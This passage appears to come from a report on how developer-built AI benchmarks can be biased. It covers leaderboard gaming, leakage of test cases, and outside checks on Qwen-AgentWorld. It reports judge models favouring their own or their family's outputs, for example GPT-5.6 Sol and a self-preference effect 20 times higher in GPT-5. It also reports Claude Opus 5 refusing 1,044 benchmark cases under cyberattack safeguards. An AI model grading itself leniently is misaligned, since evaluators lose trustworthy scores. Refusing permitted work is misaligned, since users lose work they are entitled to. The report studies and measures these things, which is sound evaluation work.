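The researchers' 50 points imply a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the 11 points from LMArena's operators imply about 5. The two sides are mostly measuring different things. LMArena counts only luck, the points a version would lose if the test were repeated. The researchers' simulation also includes the gain from finding a version that voters actually prefer. That gain lasts, but only developers who can test many versions get it.

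Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the error margins overlap, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can keep the better of two scores benefits from noise. The blogger Simon Willison also complained that LMArena's first replies didn't address developers hiding their lower scores. LMArena has since said that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

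Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in this dispute too.

Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes, so a version that scores well by luck eventually loses its advantage. This is the operators' best defence, but it doesn't apply to a fixed benchmark. A developer-made benchmark usually has one set of cases, so a version that suits those cases by chance keeps its advantage for as long as people use them. The developer can also test every version in private without needing permission.

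Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on similar data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed little benefit. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, unlike the live leaderboard, is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model. But many developer-made benchmarks are also fixed sets marked by a language model, so the ArenaHard result may be the more relevant one for them.

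### Judges that favour their own family

A judge model may also prefer text from its own developer's models. This is difficult to measure because those models may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had open-weight models from four families judge pairs of answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A simpler comparison, between the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen's answers and its average of 46% for other families' answers, gives a gap of 16 points. That overstates the bias because the other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly.

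Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same idea with newer models. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All eight favoured themselves, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias, so they were probably responding more to familiar style or reasoning than to a name.

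The judges also marked each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria. The marks give a less consistent picture than the rankings:

| Judge | Places by which it favours its own answers | Difference from other judges' marks for those answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

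GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition. It is probably a strict marker that is less strict with itself. To detect this, a tester has to check whether a judge marks its own answers higher, relative to other models' answers, than the other judges do. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agent tasks, makes this comparison for two of its judges. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the first and second models on the leaderboard, while Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11.

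Precise criteria don't stop models from favouring their own outputs when they act as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used coding tasks in which a program could check every criterion. Most judges were still more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. For GPT-5 the risk was 20 times higher, but 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so the ratio compares small numbers. On a medical benchmark with less objective criteria, self-preference raised GPT-5's score for its own outputs by about 4 points out of 100.

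Judge models that prefer their own output don't always prefer that of related models. On that medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, slightly harshly, and that Llama judges didn't strongly favour themselves or their family. In *K-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a sibling model second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

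*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear evidence that models favour their own writing over other models'. It reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The models strongly preferred model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment could have missed a small bias but would almost certainly have detected one of ten points.

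A similar bias could arise when a model writes the test. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found that models did only half a point better on average on tasks written by their own family, but the difference was large for some models. GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Without its own family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead of it.

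Many recent models favour their own family when used as judges. The strength of this preference varies greatly, and it can be larger than the gap between leading models. It gives a developer an advantage only when the judge is related to the developer's model. On AgentWorldBench, the judge is related to GPT-5.4, not Qwen's model, and it had the real observation to compare with, which may have limited any preference.

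### Developers that rank a rival first

Developers sometimes publish benchmarks on which a rival's model comes first. OpenAI built GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe as a test of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of experienced professionals. When OpenAI released it in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Rivals also led three of the ten document benchmarks in Omer's count, and GPT-5.4 came first on the Qwen team's rule-based checks.

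These cases are good evidence against dismissing every developer-made benchmark. Developers' methods don't always come first on the benchmarks they design, and some developers publish those results anyway.

When a model loses on its developer's own benchmark, that doesn't show the benchmark is unbiased. If the model is actually five points worse than the best rival and the benchmark's design favours it by three, it will still lose by two. A few published losses also don't show how common losses are, because outsiders can't count the benchmarks that developers built but never published.

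Without other information about a new benchmark, a reader can reasonably expect the developer's model to do somewhat worse in a neutral evaluation, but how much worse is uncertain. In bioinformatics, new methods' win rate fell by 22 to 30 percentage points in neutral comparisons, but nobody has made the same measurement for AI models across a large set of benchmarks. The AI figures cover single sources of bias, such as about 4 points out of 100 for GPT-5 marking its own medical answers, and they can't simply be added up. Biases of this size probably wouldn't erase a 20-point lead but could easily erase a lead of half a point. Whether a particular lead would disappear depends on that benchmark's cases, judge and training data, so it can't be determined from an average across other benchmarks.

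## Checking a developer's result from outside

Figures from other benchmarks can't show whether Qwen-AgentWorld's lead is real, so somebody outside Qwen has to check it. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Check | What it takes | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the averages | The published table and an hour | Arithmetic errors and a ranking that depends on the weights | Any bias already in the domain scores |
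| Rescore predictions with other judges | Saved or new predictions and a judge model | A judge that favours certain models | A rubric that rewards the wrong things |
| Run newer models under the official protocol | Usually tens or hundreds of dollars | An outdated ranking | Cases that suit the developer's model |
| Collect fresh trajectories | Working environments and an agent | Cases that suit the developer's model, or leaked test data | Errors that build up over a whole task |
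| Use the model as a simulator | A real environment for comparison | Errors that mislead an agent | The reason for a failure |

At least three outside teams published relevant results in October 2026. None of them tested the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, which came first on AgentWorldBench, and each had a method or model of its own to promote. A fully neutral evaluation doesn't seem to exist yet.

Public comment adds little. On the Hugging Face page for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a reader posted a critique written by another Qwen model, Qwen3.7. Its objections, that the team controlled the rubric and that nobody had replicated the results, are fair, but the critique includes no new measurements.

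### Working from the published files

Recomputing the averages takes only a spreadsheet. Doing this for AgentWorldBench revealed a small error in the winner's overall score and showed that leaving out either Terminal or Search changes which model comes first.

Rescoring with other judges tests whether a result depends on the judge. To check Qwen-AgentWorld's lead over GPT-5.4, an outsider could use judges from Google and Anthropic, since neither company made either model. Each judge would score both models' predictions on the same cases, and the outsider would compare the average differences between the two models. If GPT-5.2 scored Qwen-AgentWorld half a point higher and the other two judges scored it a point lower, the lead would depend on the judge. If all three scored it higher, the lead could still come from the rubric they share.

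An outsider without the Qwen team's saved predictions can generate new ones for most of the models, but not for the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, whose weights weren't released at launch.

### Running newer models

Long and colleagues ran two newer models on four domains with the official prompt and judge. The table shows their results next to scores from *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

| Model and setup | Tested by | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web | Average |
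|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | Qwen | 57.73 | 68.49 | 60.20 | 50.98 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | Qwen | 53.96 | 65.63 | 58.17 | 49.55 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen | 59.18 | 64.10 | 61.50 | 54.66 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 53.69 | 66.29 | 60.00 | 51.80 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary prompt | Long and colleagues | 55.76 | 65.87 | 62.80 | 54.23 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ordinary prompt | Long and colleagues | 60.65 | 63.50 | 57.25 | 52.50 | 58.5 |
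| GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env | Long and colleagues | 65.42 | 70.59 | 65.10 | 59.55 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Trace2Env | Long and colleagues | 64.12 | 70.17 | 65.50 | 57.85 | 64.4 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as the larger Qwen-AgentWorld in these domains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored three points higher than the Qwen model on Terminal and five points lower on software engineering. The table leaves out Search, where Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest score in June, so it doesn't show which model would now lead overall.

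The two teams' scores are only roughly comparable. Long and colleagues didn't rerun any model from Qwen's table, so nobody can tell whether their setup generally gave higher or lower scores than Qwen's. Settings such as temperature may have differed, and companies can change the models they serve, including the one used as the judge. Scores also vary by chance, and a gap of two or three points in a single domain is close to the margin of error.

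An outsider can correct for some of this by rerunning a model from the published table as an anchor:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S_{\text{new}} + (A_{\text{published}} - A_{\text{rerun}})$$

Here $S_{\text{new}}$ is a new model's score, and the two $A$ terms are the anchor's published and rerun scores. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld is a convenient anchor because anyone can download it. Its published Terminal score is 53.96, so if it scored 52.46 in the new run, the outsider would add 1.5 points to the other new Terminal scores. The correction assumes the change in setup affects every model equally. Using two or three anchors from different developers would test that assumption.

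These runs are cheap. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to predict all 1,226 cases in the four domains would cost about $70, based on the costs per case that Long and colleagues report for a basic version of their software. The full version of Trace2Env would cost about $310.

### Adding a record of past sessions

Trace2Env raised scores by giving the model an organised record of past sessions, which Long and colleagues call a worldbook. A language model builds the worldbook from logs. The worldbook lists the possible actions and the facts to track, and includes examples of real turns and rules inferred from them. During a simulation, the model looks up whatever seems relevant, then proposes an observation and any changes to the current state. A program checks those changes before saving them.

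Long and colleagues tested the parts separately on Terminal with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Setup | Terminal score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.76 |
| Prompt with five similar turns from past sessions | 58.42 |
| Prompt with worldbook material added | 59.07 |
| Trace2Env's software without the worldbook | 60.06 |
| Full Trace2Env | 65.42 |

Neither the worldbook nor the software alone gave half of the full system's gain. But the full system isn't always necessary. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Android, adding five similar turns to the prompt gave a score of 66.50, compared with 65.10 for Trace2Env, a difference within the margin of error.

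Over the four domains, Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 5.5 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 5.9. Qwen's training raised its larger model's average by 4.0 points over all seven domains. These gains are only roughly comparable because the base models and domains differ, but a developer with good logs may gain more from using them than from switching between the top few models. Long and colleagues didn't try Trace2Env with Qwen-AgentWorld, so we don't know whether the two gains would add together.

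### Testing on fresh cases

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model on cases that Qwen didn't choose. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which has its own world model. Their benchmark has 1,632 cases covering code, business tools, games, maths and science, and dialogue. For each case, they ran the final action in a fixed copy of the environment to get the reference observation. A program passes predictions that clearly match the reference and fails those that clearly contradict it, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, decides the rest. A prediction fails if it contains a wrong number, even if it looks right.

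Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.46% of the cases on GlobeBench and came 15th of 20 models. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%. Most of the other models are newer than Qwen's, so the most useful comparison is with Claude Opus 4.8, the only other model tested on both benchmarks. Opus 4.8 led the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld by 0.2 points on AgentWorldBench, but on GlobeBench it passed 327 cases while Qwen-AgentWorld passed 236. That difference is much too large to be due to chance.

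This result shows that a high score on AgentWorldBench may not carry over to other environments, but it doesn't prove that AgentWorldBench favours Qwen's model. The near-tie on AgentWorldBench depended on Opus 4.8's unusually low MCP score. GlobeBench also covers different environments, and 955 of its cases run on simulators whose rules the Patronus team wrote. A model trained on one style of prompt may do worse with another. Patronus built GlobeBench, but its own world model came 19th.

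In 977 of GlobeBench's cases, the action changes something not named in the action. For example, deleting one database record can also affect others that depend on it. Models passed 5.1% of these cases on average, compared with 43.5% of cases in which nothing changed. A benchmark with fewer such cases could produce a different ranking of the models.

A model's score also depends on how missing answers are counted. Claude Opus 5 refused 1,044 cases, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and Saban and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. It therefore scored 15.93%, although it passed about 44% of the cases it answered. They reported the refusals and released every model's outputs with the judge's records, so outsiders can recalculate the scores with refusals counted differently.

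Checking a single claim would take far fewer cases. Qwen-AgentWorld's lead over GPT-5.4 on Terminal is 4.0 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a tester needs a standard error of about 4.0/2.8, or 1.43. In Long and colleagues' Terminal comparison, 76 trajectories gave a standard error of 1.27. If the new scores vary by a similar amount, the number of trajectories needed is:

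$$76 \times \left(\frac{1.27}{1.43}\right)^2 \approx 60$$

Taking about five cases from each gives roughly 300 cases. Long and colleagues recorded 20 new Terminal and 50 new Web trajectories to build their worldbooks, so a small team can collect data on this scale.

### Testing the model in use

Li and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, tested the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld as a planning tool. An agent attempted each task up to 16 times in simulation, and the simulator picked the attempt that looked best. The researchers then ran that attempt's actions in the real environment. The tasks covered customer service (τ-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and office work (OfficeBench).

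They compared Qwen-AgentWorld with two simulators based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model it was trained from. One used a fixed prompt, and the other, their own method, could send read-only queries to the real system. The table pools results for 16 attempts. The last column shows the agent's success rate in the real environment.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed prompt | Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | Read-only queries | Real environment |
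|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 164 | 25.6% | 62.8% | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| AppWorld | 585 | 14.0% | 28.5% | 45.3% | 81.4% |
| OfficeBench | 300 | 17.0% | 54.0% | 61.7% | 69.3% |

Li and colleagues also tried one and four attempts, and split the tasks into eight groups, for 24 comparisons in all. Qwen-AgentWorld did better than the fixed prompt and worse than the simulator with read-only queries in all 24. Its average success rate was 40.7%, compared with 16.4% for the fixed prompt and 53.1% for the simulator with queries.

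This is good outside evidence that Qwen's training made its model a better simulator, but the size of the gain is less certain. The fixed prompt often left out records that the simulator needed, so it predicted empty folders and missing files. The simulator got only 6.9% of observations right on AppWorld and 5.9% on OfficeBench. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 20.0% task success with 16 attempts, slightly below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 21.2%, even though GPT-5.4 scored more than ten points higher on AgentWorldBench. The fixed prompt probably limited both models' performance.

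The test also doesn't isolate simulation skill. Li and colleagues generally had one model both choose the actions and predict their results, but they don't make clear whether Qwen-AgentWorld did both. If it did, some of its advantage could come from choosing better actions.

The method with read-only queries does better partly because it can access the real system while predicting, which Qwen-AgentWorld couldn't do. Li and colleagues also tested a version that had to choose all its queries before reading any results. With 16 attempts, it averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.9% for Qwen-AgentWorld and 61.3% for the full method. Much of the full method's lead therefore seems to come from using earlier results to choose later queries.

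However, when the follow-up queries were removed in this last comparison, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost exactly the same number of tasks in seven of the eight groups, including 41 of 258 in the hardest AppWorld group. Two such different models would rarely match so closely, so outsiders' tables need recomputing as much as developers' do, and someone should check the underlying runs before relying on this result.

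A clearer test would give Qwen-AgentWorld the same read-only tools and keep the agent fixed. Combined with a replay test, it would show how much Qwen's training adds once every simulator can look up the facts.

### What happens after publication

Outsiders need the test cases to check a result, but publishing them makes later scores harder to trust. A developer may train on the cases deliberately or collect them by accident with other web data. A high score from a model trained after June 2026 could therefore partly reflect memorization of the cases.

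AgentWorldBench is especially exposed because its prompts contain answers to other cases. The prompt for turn 20 of a trajectory includes the real observations from turns 1 to 19, so if turn 6 is also a test case, the prompt contains its answer. Every case except the last from each trajectory has its answer in a later prompt. Terminal has 354 cases from 76 trajectories, so this affects 278 of them, or 79%. A model that answers each case separately can't exploit this, but a model trained on the prompts could, as could a simulator that searches them.

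Publication also lets developers extract knowledge about the environments from the trajectories. Long and colleagues did this openly for Android and software engineering. They used a safeguard called cross-fitting, in which they divided the trajectories into five groups and predicted each group's cases with a worldbook built from the other four. They kept trajectories for the same task in one group.

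If case $i$ belongs to group $k(i)$, and $K_{-k(i)}$ is the worldbook built without that group, the prediction is:

$$\hat{o}_i = f\big(h_i,\, a_i,\, K_{-k(i)}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the case's history and $a_i$ is the action. Cross-fitting keeps a trajectory's answers out of the worldbook used to predict them, but it can't remove anything the underlying model learned in training.

Long and colleagues built the Terminal worldbook from separate recordings, but 42 of the 354 test cases came from tasks that also appeared in those recordings. Their Terminal results show how much this overlap can matter. The table shows how much the worldbook added to the score of Trace2Env's software.

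| Terminal cases | Number | Gain with GPT-5.6 Sol | Gain with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task also in the worldbook's recordings | 42 | 17.86 | 12.86 |
| Task not in the recordings | 312 | 3.69 | 0.61 |
| All | 354 | 5.37 | 2.06 |

The 42 overlapping cases are 12% of the total but account for 39% of the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Without them, DeepSeek's gain is indistinguishable from zero. On Web, the overlap made little difference. Anyone who builds a simulator from logs should therefore report results separately for tasks that the logs don't cover.

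A hidden test set would help to detect leakage into a model's training. The Qwen team kept only a random half of the cases it had collected, so it could give the other half to an outside group, provided it has never trained on them. The group would compare a new model's scores on the public and hidden cases with those of a model that predates the benchmark:

$$L = (P_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{new}}) - (P_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

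Suppose the new model scores 62 on the public cases ($P$) and 56 on the hidden ones ($H$), while the old model scores 55 and 54. The old model's one-point gap suggests that the public cases are one point easier, so the estimated leakage $L$ is the other five points of the new model's six-point gap. This estimate has its own margin of error, and it works only as long as the hidden cases stay hidden, so a tester would have to run them without letting the model's provider keep the prompts.

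### What a developer should disclose

Most of these checks would be cheaper and more informative if developers published more. For a new benchmark, the items below matter most.

| What to publish | The failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every model's predictions, with the judge's mark on each dimension | A lead that comes from tidy formatting, or a judge that favours one model |
| The full ranking from each judge, with error margins | A first place that depends on the choice of judge or on luck |
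| The scoring formula, the weights and any other versions considered | Weights chosen because they favoured the developer's model |
| The number of refusals and unscorable predictions, and how they counted | A low score caused by missing answers, or averages that cover different cases |
| The judge and judge prompts used in training | A model trained to please the benchmark's own judge |
| The system prompts used in training and testing | An advantage from a familiar prompt |
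| The trajectory, task, source and recording agent for each case | Overstated sample sizes, or an advantage from in-house tasks or familiar agents |
| Overlap between training and test data, by task, app, website and code repository | Memorised answers or knowledge of particular test environments |
| Scores before and after removing self-praise from predictions | Marks gained without better simulation |
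| Downloadable weights, or lasting access to a fixed version of each ranked model | A result that nobody can reproduce |
| Results on hidden cases held by an outside group | Leakage after publication |
| Replay results for at least one environment | Good single-turn scores from a simulator that misleads agents |
| Control runs with mismatched observations and random rewards, like those of Che and colleagues, for any claim that prediction training improves agents | Gains that don't come from learning about the environment |
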